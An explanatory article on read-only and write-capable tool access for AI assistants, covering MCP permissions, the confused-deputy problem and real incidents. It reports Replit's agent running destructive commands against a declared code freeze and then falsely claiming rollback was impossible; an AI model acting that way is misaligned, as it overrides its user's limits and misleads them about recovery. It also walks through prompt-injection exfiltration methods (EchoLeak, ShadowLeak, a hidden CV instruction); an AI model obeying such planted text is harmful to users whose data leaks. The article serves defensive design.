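# Read-only and write-capable tool access for conversational AI assistants

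## What it means for a chat assistant to read or to write

A conversational AI assistant is a program built around a language model, which generates replies to the requests a person types. On its own, the model produces only text. Companies make these assistants more useful by connecting them to outside software, such as a mailbox, a file store or a customer database. They do this through tools, which are functions in that software that the model can call during a conversation. Some tools only return information, while others change something by editing a record, sending a message, deleting a file or buying a ticket. An assistant is read-only if all its tools only return information.

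A connector links an assistant to an outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to AI assistants, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. By May 2026, the US National Security Agency was calling MCP the de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) and warning that its use had spread faster than its security had developed.

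### A tool call, step by step

Take a shop whose support assistant can reach the customer database. A customer, Ana, asks where her parcel is going.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks what follows into five steps. The shop's application sends Ana's message to the model, together with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model answers with a tool call. The application runs the matching code. It sends the result back to the model, and the model then writes its reply or calls another tool. What the model produces at the second step is a piece of structured text, roughly like this:

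```json
{ "name": "get_delivery_address",
  "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-1042" } }
```

At this point nothing has happened to anybody's data. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Under MCP, the application (called the client in the standard) forwards the call to the connector's server with a credential. This is usually a token, a string that the server accepts as proof that the caller may act for some account. The server looks up the address and returns it, and the client adds it to the conversation. The model then tells Ana that her parcel is going to 8 Mill Lane.

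The model proposes a tool call and other software carries it out, and nearly every control over tools applies between those two steps. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) built a runtime for AI agents around this separation, in which the model generates proposals and only the host application authorises execution.

The damage a wrong tool call can do depends partly on the assistant's credential, which usually gets too little attention. The shop could have its assistant use Ana's own login, which opens only Ana's record. Or it could use a service account that opens every customer's record and rely on the model to fill in the right customer number. The conversation would look the same either way, but with the service account, a wrong number could reach another customer's record.

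### Reads, writes and misleading names

Ana now asks the shop to send the parcel to 14 Harbour Street instead, and the model proposes a call to `update_delivery_address`. Like the earlier lookup, this call consists of a name and some arguments, but running it changes the database, which the lookup only read. Looking up the wrong record would have given Ana a wrong answer and perhaps shown her a stranger's address, while updating the wrong record would send a stranger's parcel to Harbour Street.

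A read operation is a tool call meant to return information without changing anything. A write operation creates, changes, deletes, sends or buys something. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a permission system for AI agents, separates creating from writing, so that a user can let an agent add a calendar event without letting it alter or delete existing ones. In their example of why this matters, which involves no attacker, a user asks an agent to find room in the calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting what was there.

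The method of an HTTP request often shows whether a tool reads or writes, but not always. Programs use HTTP to talk to web services, and each request carries a method. By convention, GET fetches something and POST submits something. *MCP access profiles and permissions*, documentation from the product-catalogue software company Sales Layer, describes a connector that classifies tools based on GET as reads and tools based on POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE as writes. The company had to mark two tools by hand because they control the server's cache, which changes how the server runs without changing any catalogue record.

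Elsewhere the convention that GET requests read and POST requests write fails in both directions. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* shows a plain search for "otters" sent as a POST, because the POST there only carries the MCP message, whatever the tool does. The database company MotherDuck accepts up to 2,000 characters of feedback on its documentation through a GET request, so an assistant that can only fetch web addresses could write to that feedback store.

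A tool's name is no better a guide to what a call does, so somebody has to know what the code behind it does. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the standard's July 2026 version, includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a database query as its argument. Whether it reads or writes depends entirely on the query. OpenAI advises developers to merge functions that always run in sequence. In its example, the logic of `mark_location` moves into `query_location`, which would leave a tool with "query" in its name that also marks locations. Sales Layer's `delete_attribute_set` normally moves the affected products to a default set, but with one optional argument it deletes the products too.

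### Where a restriction can sit

A builder who wants the shop's assistant to look up addresses but never change them can impose that limit at several layers, from the model down to the data. One layer is the OAuth scope. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one program access to their account in another without handing over a password, and the scope lists what that access covers. Another layer is the database role, a set of permissions that the database itself checks on every operation.

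| Layer | The restriction in the shop's case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tools shown to the model | The application leaves `update_delivery_address` off the list | The server still runs the tool for any caller who names it |
| Client settings | A user or administrator blocks the tool in the assistant's settings | Another client can call it, and someone can switch it back on |
| Connector's server | The server rejects the tool on read-only connections | Other software with the same credential can bypass the connector |
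| OAuth scope | The user's grant covers reading addresses only | Broad scopes, and service accounts that need no grant from the user |
| Database role | The role may select rows but not update them | Writes to anything outside that database |

MotherDuck's *Restricting to read-only access* describes two ways to stop an assistant from writing, each at a different layer. The company's connector offers one tool for reading, `query`, and another that can also write, `query_rw`. A user can block `query_rw` in the client, but the server still exposes it, and in the code editor Cursor the block is a setting on one person's machine that a team cannot share through its configuration files. The alternative is a special token that connects to replicas, which are copies of the database that reject all writes. The assistant may still see and call `query_rw`, but the write fails, though the copies can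 lag a few minutes behind the original database.

Blocking the dangerous tool in the client keeps the model from reaching it, but the tool would still work if called. With the replica token, the model can see the tool, but calls to it fail. The replica token is much safer, although MotherDuck sensibly recommends doing both so that the model doesn't make calls that will fail.

Hiding a tool is weak protection because the server acts on the credential, whatever tools the model is shown. If the credential allows writing, anything that obtains it can write: a second client using the same token, a caller that sends the tool's name without having seen it listed, or a different tool, such as one that runs code, through which the model can reach the same service. MotherDuck tells developers who put their own software between the assistant and MotherDuck's connector to enforce the permitted set of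 tools when calls go out as well as when the list is drawn up. It adds that a read-only query tool does not make the rest of a connector read-only. Its own connector also has tools for sharing and deleting.

Sales Layer enforces the restriction on its server, which neither lists the write tools nor accepts calls to them on a read-only connection. The user chooses the access profile on the authorisation screen or through the connection's web address. Changing the profile requires disconnecting and reconnecting, and no message in the chat can widen the access it gives.

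The general rule is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. The advice is old, but builders of connectors often ignore it. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to create, update or delete. Its example is the connector for the code-hosting site GitHub, to which users granted blanket access, allowing tools to read and write across their public and private repositories. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns against checking permissions only once at start-up, because an attacker can then exploit an outdated approval.

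### Labels on tools

Since March 2025, developers of MCP tools have been able to declare what a tool does using true-or-false labels called annotations. `readOnlyHint` indicates whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified. For tools that do modify something, `destructiveHint` distinguishes destructive changes from those that only add. Two other labels cover whether repeating a call is harmless and whether the tool reaches outside parties.

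If a tool's author supplies no labels, a client should by default assume that the tool writes, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and deals with the outside world. But the standard's maintainers conceded in a March 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that many servers come without labels and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Clients most often use the labels to decide when to interrupt the user. A client might run `get_delivery_address` immediately because its author marked it read-only, but show a confirmation before running `update_delivery_address`. This works well when the shop wrote both the assistant and the connector. When a stranger wrote the connector, the stranger decides whether the user gets asked. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while the labels were still a proposal, wondering what a client could do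 with a flag it had no reason to trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint and require clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers.

The protocol does not check a tool's label against its behaviour. An author can label a tool read-only when it deletes files, either deliberately or by mistake. A label can also go out of date, because the operator of a server that users have already approved can often change what the server does without new approval, according to the NSA. The maintainers say of the labels, "They aren't enforcement", and recommend network controls and sandboxes (sealed environments for running code) to anyone who needs a guarantee.

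### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The risks described so far are mistakes, such as using a wrong customer number or reading too much into a request. The harder problem is that someone other than the user can steer the model.

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, means putting text into material that a model will read so that the model follows someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant with no access to the recruiter's system can still inject instructions by hiding a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate.

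In the shop, the attacker could be anyone who can write to the support mailbox. An email arrives saying that customer C-1042 has moved and that the assistant should update the address. The assistant's service account has the right to change Ana's record, even though the sender doesn't.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program with authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's essay *The Confused Deputy* (1988). *The Confused Deputy* describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.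 A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. Tymshare first patched this by letting the compiler choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

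The shop can do the same. If the application determines the customer from Ana's login, and the tool takes only the new address as an argument, the model cannot select anyone else's record, even if an email misleads it. OpenAI recommends nearly the same design, though for accuracy rather than security. It advises that a refund tool take no order number when the application already knows which order to refund.

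A language model is in one respect a worse deputy than Hardy's compiler, which had a flaw that an engineer could find and repair. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal boundary between the two. Filters and training lower the rate of successful attacks, but he expects that they may never bring it to zero. He therefore wants ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can do, and he endorses the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the shop's assistant could change Ana's address while talking to Ana but could not make any changes after opening a stranger's email.

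Removing write access is the crudest way to apply this thinking, but a strong one, because an assistant without it can't be tricked into writing. A read-only assistant can still be tricked into leaking what it reads.

### Three arrangements

Builders can connect an assistant to an important system in broadly three ways, and Ana's change of address can be made through any of them.

With no write access, the assistant tells Ana what address the shop has on file and where on the website to change it. Because the assistant's connection only needs to look things up, every layer can enforce the restriction, down to a database role that cannot update a row.

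With approval in the chat, the model proposes `update_delivery_address`, and the client shows an approval card with the proposed action and buttons to allow or cancel it. If Ana allows it, the client sends the model's call. MCP recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call and that clients show a tool's inputs before sending them. The credential can write the whole time, so the protection depends on the client. Some safeguards resemble approval but do not require a person. For certain deletions, the Sales Layer server returns a preview first and acts only when a second call includes `confirm: true`, which the model can fill in itself. Whether a person sees the preview also depends on the client. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that a system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and should never leave that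 decision to the AI.

With a non-conversational write path, the assistant finds the record and perhaps fills in a form with 14 Harbour Street, and Ana submits the form under her own login. The model makes no write calls, so its connection can stay read-only at every layer, as it can with no write access. The shop's records can show Ana as the acting user, the person who authorized the change. A misled model can still put the wrong address in the form, and Ana can still submit it without reading it.

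## Two assistants that did damage with write access: Meta's account support and Replit

The shop in these examples is invented, but chat assistants from two real companies have done damage with write access. In the spring of 2026, outsiders used Meta's support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database with no attacker involved.

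### Meta's support assistant

Meta had a decent reason to let an assistant change accounts. Instagram's human support was notoriously poor, and recovering a valuable account took weeks, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). Meta reported in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that AI had made recovery faster, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada had risen by a relative 30% or more that year.

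In March 2026 Meta began rolling out a support assistant in the Facebook and Instagram apps. Meta (2026) advertised that the assistant would act for users as well as answer their questions. It would reset passwords, manage privacy settings and update profiles, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta also began offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada. These users are harder for any support desk to verify because they have not already shown who they are by logging in.

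On 31 May Meta discovered that outsiders were using the assistant to reset passwords on accounts they did not own. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter sent to Nebraska's attorney general five days later, explains the fault. A locked-out user could ask the assistant to email a password reset link. The system did not properly check that the address the person gave matched the one on the account, so it sent links to unrelated addresses. Krebs on Security describes a video from the hackers in which the assistant links a new address to the account and sends a one-time code there. In both versions, the attackers only had to show that they could read email sent to an address they had supplied.

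The fault was open for at least six weeks. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April, and Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people. The true number may be lower, because Meta described its count of 37 people in Nebraska as an upper bound that could include owners who had reset their own passwords. According to MacRumors (2026), the attackers took over the archived Obama White House account and those of the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also targeted short usernames, which people buy and sell.

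Anyone who got into an account could read the owner's direct messages, date of birth and contact details, and could reach linked accounts. Meta said it did not know what, if anything, the intruders had looked at. Some victims found that the assistant could not recover their accounts and that they had no way to reach a human.

Engadget reports that attackers could also request a reset on accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to the owner's phone, but could not get in afterwards. Talking to the assistant did not remove the requirement for that second proof.

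Meta switched the assistant off the day it discovered the abuse, cancelled the reset links the faulty code had generated, and made the affected users authenticate again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

Few other details are public. Meta maintained that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". The security journalist Whittaker wrote in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) that hackers had tricked the chatbot. If Meta is right, the chatbot was hardly tricked, because its job was to pass along the address and other software failed to reject it. Meta did not explain in its letter whether the model could see the address on file or had been instructed to compare the two addresses.

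### Replit's coding agent

Much more is public about the Replit case, mainly because the victim, Jason Lemkin, posted about it as it happened. Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, which writes the code, runs commands and works on the app's database. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent more than 100 hours over nine days in July 2025 building an app this way.

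Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to stop making changes. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. By SaaStr's account, the agent kept changing code during freezes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that wiped the live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

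The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported that it worked, in a post that LatestLY reproduces. SaaStr's explanation is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it apparently gave a confident answer without any information to base it on.

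The agent's account of its own motives deserves little weight. Tom's Hardware reports that it told Lemkin it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when prompted, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. A model produces a confession the same way it produces any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm that an agent doing development work had deleted production data.

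According to SaaStr's account, the app had only one database, so the agent had been experimenting on the live records from the beginning. Developers normally test changes on a separate copy, and Lemkin's team had assumed that Replit worked this way too.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV. That weekend, Replit started work on giving each app separate development and production databases, which Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes as a beta release. The company also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation on rollbacks, and promised a mode for planning with the agent without risking code. Replit (2025) announced this mode, called Plan mode, in September.

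### An instruction not to write and the inability to write

The freeze in place when Replit's agent deleted the data was an instruction Lemkin had typed, not a setting, though Fortune (2025) described the system as being in a "code and action freeze." SaaStr says Replit's design made a real freeze impossible to enforce. The agent could change the app even when users only wanted to discuss it.

An instruction and a missing permission act on different sides of the gap between the model's proposal and its execution. Suppose that during the freeze the model proposes this command:

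```sql
DELETE FROM executives;
```

The instruction is part of the text that the model reads, along with the code, the error messages and everything else in a long conversation. It makes the model less likely to write the command, but has no effect once the command is written. The database software does not read the conversation, so it deletes the rows if the agent's credential allows it.

The database checks permissions after the model has written a command. If the model doesn't have permission to delete data, the database will return an error every time it tries, whatever the reason, including a mistake or an attacker's instructions.

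Repeating an instruction or putting it in capitals may improve the odds that an agent follows it, but small risks add up over a long job. If an agent respects a freeze 999 times out of 1,000 when something in its work pushes it towards a change, and each occasion is independent, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 occasions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. These numbers are made up, but an agent that works for a hundred hours takes many steps, and a single violation can be enough to delete the database.

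Fortune reported that the agent admitted to running unauthorized commands. Lemkin had forbidden them, but the database ran them anyway because Replit had given the agent access that allowed them.

Instructions are still useful for limits that are too complicated to build into a permission system, such as leaving the login page alone until a colleague has looked at it. They are adequate when a violation would be easy to undo.

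Replit's later changes include both kinds of protection. The separate databases limit what the agent has permission to do. In documentation from after June 2026, Replit states that the agent cannot modify the production database. An app finds its database through the variable `DATABASE_URL`, which has one value in the agent's workspace and another in the published app, so a command that the agent runs in the workspace reaches the development database. To look at live data, the agent reads a replica that accepts no writes, much like the one MotherDuck offers. With this arrangement, an agent's deletion would have hit test data even if Lemkin had forgotten to mention a freeze.

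However, some apps keep their live data in an outside database and store its connection details in the Replit project. The restriction covers Replit's own production database and would not obviously protect an outside one.

Plan mode is harder to classify because Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode* does not specify what enforces it. The document describes a toggle that makes the agent read-only, so it reads the project but does not change any files. In *New agent Build & Plan modes*, a forum user named Steve asked the agent whether the mode completely guaranteed that nothing would change, and the agent said it did not. This is weak evidence, since Lemkin's agent had also been wrong about Replit's features.

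Undated documentation that appears to be newer doesn't mention a toggle. In it, Replit tells users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and to say explicitly if they don't want the plan carried out. If the product now works this way, a user who wants to talk without changing any code is again relying on an instruction, although the agent still can't reach the production database.

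### Which arrangement would have prevented the harm

Read-only tools would have prevented both incidents. Meta's assistant could still have explained how recovery works and sent people to the ordinary reset page. But Meta built the assistant because the ordinary recovery process was failing people, and many of them would have been stuck again. Replit would have given up much less by blocking writes only to the live database. A coding agent needs some write access to be useful, but it can do nearly all of its work without changing that database.

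An approval card would have been useless at Meta because it would have appeared in the chat, where the thief would have approved it. Approval cards confirm that the person at the keyboard wants a change, and Meta didn't know who that person was. Sending the request to the account's owner, at the address on file or on a phone that was already logged in, would have worked, but that is a separately authenticated step outside the conversation.

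A card would probably have worked in Lemkin's case. He was the right person to ask, and he had already requested this kind of check with his rule about showing all proposed changes. Software that enforced the rule would have held each command until he pressed a button. But he might not have read the card, because an agent that works for a hundred hours could produce hundreds of them, and people stop reading. Lemkin also believed he had a separate test database, so a card proposing to clear "the database" might have looked harmless to him. To be of much use, the card would have had to warn him that the records were live.

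A form outside the conversation would have protected Lemkin too, and Replit now has something close to one. When a user publishes an app, Replit flags any database changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and applies the changes only after the user approves them. To edit live records directly, the user opens the database tool and manually turns on editing. A user can still lose data when publishing, because Replit drops the data in a renamed column unless the user confirms the rename.

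A form would have helped Meta only if it had checked identity properly. Meta traced the problem to a missing check in Instagram's "recovery entry point", and a web form that used the same entry point could also have sent reset links to strangers. Because locked-out users can't log in, the form would have to verify them another way, such as through the address on file or a second factor.

Meta could also have kept the assistant's write access but not let it choose where to send the reset link. The reset tool would take no email address, just like OpenAI's refund tool that takes no order number, and the server would always use the address on file. A stranger could then trigger an unwanted email to the owner but could not receive the link. This is the easiest fix and probably the best for most users. It doesn't help people who have lost access to their old mailbox, who need another way to show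 that the account is theirs.

### Were these ordinary access-control failures?

A security engineer could fairly object that neither story has much to do with AI. Meta's software failed to compare two email addresses, and Replit let a development tool write to live data. These are old mistakes, and a badly written web form or a careless script could have done the same damage. The programmer Willison (2026) thought the Meta case barely counted as prompt injection, and advised companies not to connect support bots to anything that allows an account takeover in one step. Meta's defence of its tool amounts to much the same argument. The main repairs were also to checks and permissions, and neither company suggested that a better-behaved model would have been enough.

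This explanation of what was broken is mostly right, especially for Meta. Meta's assistant was a confused deputy, with authority over accounts that the people talking to it did not have. Confused deputies existed long before language models, and people can be confused deputies too. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, compared the assistant to support staff whom callers talk into giving away access.

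But a support worker might become suspicious on hearing the same request for the fifth time in a day. Meta advertised an assistant that was available around the clock and typically responded in under five seconds. The 20,225 accounts averaged about 460 a day over the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May, although the real pace was surely uneven. A faulty web form would have been just as fast and would also have accepted repeated requests, so automation explains the scale better than conversation does.

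Unlike a form, a chat has no fixed fields. A password reset form might ask for a username and have no box for a new email address, so an ordinary visitor can't submit one. In a chat, people can type anything, and the model may pass it to a tool as an argument. The tool's code then has to reject every value that a form would never have let through. Trying this also takes no technical skill, and the instructions for abusing Meta's assistant spread on Telegram as ordinary messages. Paganini concludes in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* that an assistant with authority over account ownership is part of a company's security perimeter, though Meta seems to have treated its assistant more as a help page with extra features.

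The objection is weaker for Replit. Giving the agent write access was an ordinary mistake, but an ordinary script with the same access would have deleted the database only if someone had written the deletion into it, perhaps by accident. Lemkin's agent generated the deletion itself, in the middle of other work and against his orders.

The chat also gave Lemkin a false idea of how much control he had. An agent that answers in sentences seems able to follow orders in a way that a database console does not, so Lemkin kept giving it orders, but he needed a setting that Replit did not have.

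The agent also made the false statement about the rollback in the conversation, and no restriction on its write access would have prevented that, because it only had to produce text. If Lemkin had believed the statement, he might have given up on data he could still recover. He told Fortune that knowing more about AI would not have prevented the deletion, but that he would have challenged the agent's account of it.

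## Read-only assistants that still leaked data

Read-only tools would have prevented the damage at Meta and Replit because they protect the integrity of data, meaning that nobody can alter or destroy it without permission. They do not ensure confidentiality, which means that only people entitled to the data can see it. A read-only assistant can breach confidentiality during ordinary use, because its job is usually to read private data.

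### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's own emails, documents and chats. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a stranger could extract private data from it by emailing one of its users. The flaw is known as EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into parts. Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with the company's own material and followed the instructions in the email. It then collected other data the victim could see and encoded it in a web request that the attacker could observe. Copilot did not need a tool that could change or send anything.

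The last step works because asking for something on the web also sends something. To show an image stored on another server, a program has to send that server the image's address, and an address can carry extra text after a question mark. Suppose a hidden instruction tells an assistant to end its answer with a logo, and to put the most sensitive figure it can find in the logo's address. The attacker's server then receives a request like this:

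```http
GET /logo.png?note=offer-price-41-million
```

The attacker reads the figure in the server's log. The data left with the request, whether or not the server sends back a logo. The model may not have called a tool. It wrote some text, and the chat window loaded the image. In that case, a permission system that checks only tool calls would have missed the leak.

Links can leak data in the same way, except that someone usually has to click them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which became known in February 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

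The EchoLeak attack did not require the user to click anything, and according to *EchoLeak* (2025), it also got past three of Microsoft's defences. A filter meant to catch prompt injections missed the email, and the software that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed a less common way of writing them. The third defence allowed the page to load content only from a list of approved domains, but the list included a Microsoft Teams preview service. The attackers routed their request through that service, which fetched their address on Copilot's behalf, so it was a confused deputy too. A list of approved destinations does not prevent leaks if any service on it will forward requests elsewhere.

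Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Aim's work on it dates from January 2025, and the public advisory from 11 June. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the service it hosts and reported no known attacks on customers. EchoLeak worked on a widely sold product, but there is no sign that any company lost data to it.

### Lookups that carry data out

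In EchoLeak, the data left through content that the chat loaded, but data can also leave through a tool that everybody would classify as read-only. ShadowLeak, another flaw from 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which gathers material and writes long reports, when a user had connected it to Gmail and let it browse the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an email with visually hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data.

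Searching an inbox and opening a web page are both read operations, but together they sent the inbox's contents to a stranger. The web request came from the research agent's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on a company's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after receiving the report. As with EchoLeak, there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

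Search, browsing and lookup tools send the query itself to a third party, whose server can log it, as the security company PromptArmor points out in *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*. If the shop's assistant checks Ana's new address with an outside postcode service, for example, it has to send the address to that service. This is fine if the shop chose the service and trusts it, but if the assistant picked the service because of text in an email, sending the address leaks it.

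These lookups still count as read operations because the definition doesn't cover what the request contains. Anyone who sorts tools into reads and writes has to decide how to classify a web fetch. Researchers made this decision when they classified the tools in AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing attacks on agents and defenses against them.

Read-only tools can also expose an assistant to conventional software exploits. PromptArmor notes that tools for reading email may download attachments so that the model can parse them, and a malicious attachment can exploit a flaw in the parser.

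Companies can close some of these routes by giving up features. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon stopped its assistant Amazon Q for Business from displaying links after learning that it could leak data. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, restricts outgoing connections for the same reason. An assistant that can't show links or open live pages is less useful, especially for research, because users can't easily check where its answers came from.

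### A database query that anyone could run

The consultancy Evil Martians found a leak in its own assistant, Ocean, that didn't require an attacker. *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) describes Ocean, which works inside the application the firm uses to manage staffing, time off, payments and other internal business. Ocean answered employees' questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Its query tool accepted a single `SELECT`, which reads data, and rejected commands such as `UPDATE` and `DELETE`.

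The developers had restricted what Ocean could change but not what it could reveal, because most of the data was already open to the whole company. Then the firm moved its peer reviews into the application. The chief executive asked whether Ocean exposed those too, and the developers weren't sure.

They tested it on demo data by asking for all active review assignments, including feedback and scores. The request contained no trick or hidden instruction. Ocean returned the written feedback and scores, along with a column of reviewers' names that nobody had requested. Platonov and Turner do not report that any employee obtained a real colleague's scores this way, but nothing in the query tool would have prevented it.

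The application already had rules about who could see a review, written in Action Policy, a software library that narrows a set of records to those the current user may see. Ocean's SQL bypassed the library by querying the database directly. The query worked because the application's own connection could read everything, much like the service account in Ana's shop. Platonov and Turner call this a confused deputy without an attacker, because the request was a reasonable question from an employee.

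### Why a database role would not have been enough

A database role that can select rows but not update them would still have allowed the query that leaked the scores. Such a role is one of the strongest ways to stop an assistant from writing, but Ocean's existing read-only check, which ran in the application's code, already blocked writes.

Some databases can go further by giving each user a separate role and filtering the rows that the role can read. Evil Martians' application runs on SQLite, which has neither feature. Even with a different database, the developers would have had to duplicate rules that were already in the application's code. For example, an employee may know that a review assignment exists without being allowed to see the score, and may see it only because they are the reviewer and the review cycle is still active. These rules reflect how the firm works, and the two copies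 could become inconsistent.

The developers considered removing SQL, but Ocean was useful because it could answer questions they hadn't anticipated. They didn't want privacy to depend on home-made software that rewrote every query to insert the rules. They built a version that generated a separate lookup tool from each rule. It worked, but they deleted most of it because it was harder to audit than the rules it protected.

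### The fix, step by step

Consider a query like this one, which would have passed the old check because it is a single `SELECT`:

```sql
SELECT reviewee_id, due_at, core_work_score
FROM peer_reviews;
```

The new design starts with a declaration for each kind of record, in the same policy code that governs the rest of the application. Each declaration lists the rows and, separately, the columns that Ocean may return. For peer reviews, the rows are the active assignments in which the current user is the reviewer, and the columns hold identifiers and dates but no feedback or scores. Ocean can't query a table that has no declaration, so a developer who adds a table and forgets about Ocean does not expose it.

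When the model submits SQL, a parser identifies every table in the query. The tool runs the query only if Ocean has unrestricted access to all of them. The query above fails this test, so the tool rejects it and returns a message directing the model to a second tool, `authorized_model_query`.

With the second tool, the model specifies a record type, columns and some simple filters instead of writing SQL. The application then applies the row rule for the logged-in user and permits only columns on an allowlist. If the model requests `core_work_score`, the tool returns a list of the available columns, and the model can try again.

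Finally, the model can use the identifiers it receives in ordinary SQL on the open tables. In one development run, an employee asked which projects they had shared with the people they were due to review. Ocean looked up the permitted assignments through the second tool and then searched the staffing records with SQL. This took at least six tool calls, whereas the old version could have joined the tables in one query.

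The developers then repeated their test, asking explicitly for the hidden fields. Ocean returned two assignments, one pending and one submitted, with names and dates but no feedback or scores. The scores never reached the model, so no wording of the question could have made Ocean reveal them. Withholding data from a model differs from telling it not to reveal the data, just as a missing write permission differs from Lemkin's code freeze.

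The fix also made Ocean too cautious for a while. When asked to show all the reviews happening in the company, it answered that it had no tool for that, although it could have shown the ones the user was allowed to see. The developers changed its instructions to explain that "all" means everything visible to the current user. An instruction works well here because, if Ocean doesn't follow it, the worst outcome is an unhelpful answer.

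Fourteen automated tests now check how Ocean responds to awkward questions. One plants a secret value in the settings table, asks Ocean to print the whole table, and fails if the secret appears. Platonov and Turner acknowledge that these tests cover only failures they can already name. They suggest that anyone giving an assistant SQL access should ask a question that the label "read-only" leaves open: "When your assistant runs a query, whose permissions actually apply?"

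### Shane Mac's bank balances

Ocean read and revealed the data within one application, but an assistant connected to several can read data in one and reveal it in another. The technology founder and investor Shane Mac discovered this in early October 2026 with Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, reports that the bot posted Mac's personal bank balances to the executives' channel of his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The post, a "monthly financial audit" under Mac's own name, itemised his spending on a home gym in a barn, including the drains for a septic tank.

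When Mac complained, the bot replied that it would check the channel and delete the post if it was still there. Lemkin could restore his database, but deleting the post could not make the secret private again, since colleagues might already have read it.

The bot only had to read the bank account to do this. A few days before Mac's story appeared, on 30 September, Musk had promoted a new connection that let Grok Bot "search and manage" finances through Plaid, a service that links apps to bank accounts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026). Whichever connection Mac's bot used, preventing it from moving money would have made no difference, because the harm came from an ordinary Slack message it wrote.

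Other companies also advertise read-only access. Anthropic launched Claude Personal Finance in the United States in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, reports that it also connects through Plaid, can analyse up to two years of transactions, and cannot move or invest money. This restriction is valuable because no mistake or malicious email can make Claude empty the account through that connection. But it doesn't stop the transactions from leaking, and a leak of two years of them would be embarrassing. A user who also allowed Claude to post in Slack would create the same combination of access as Mac.

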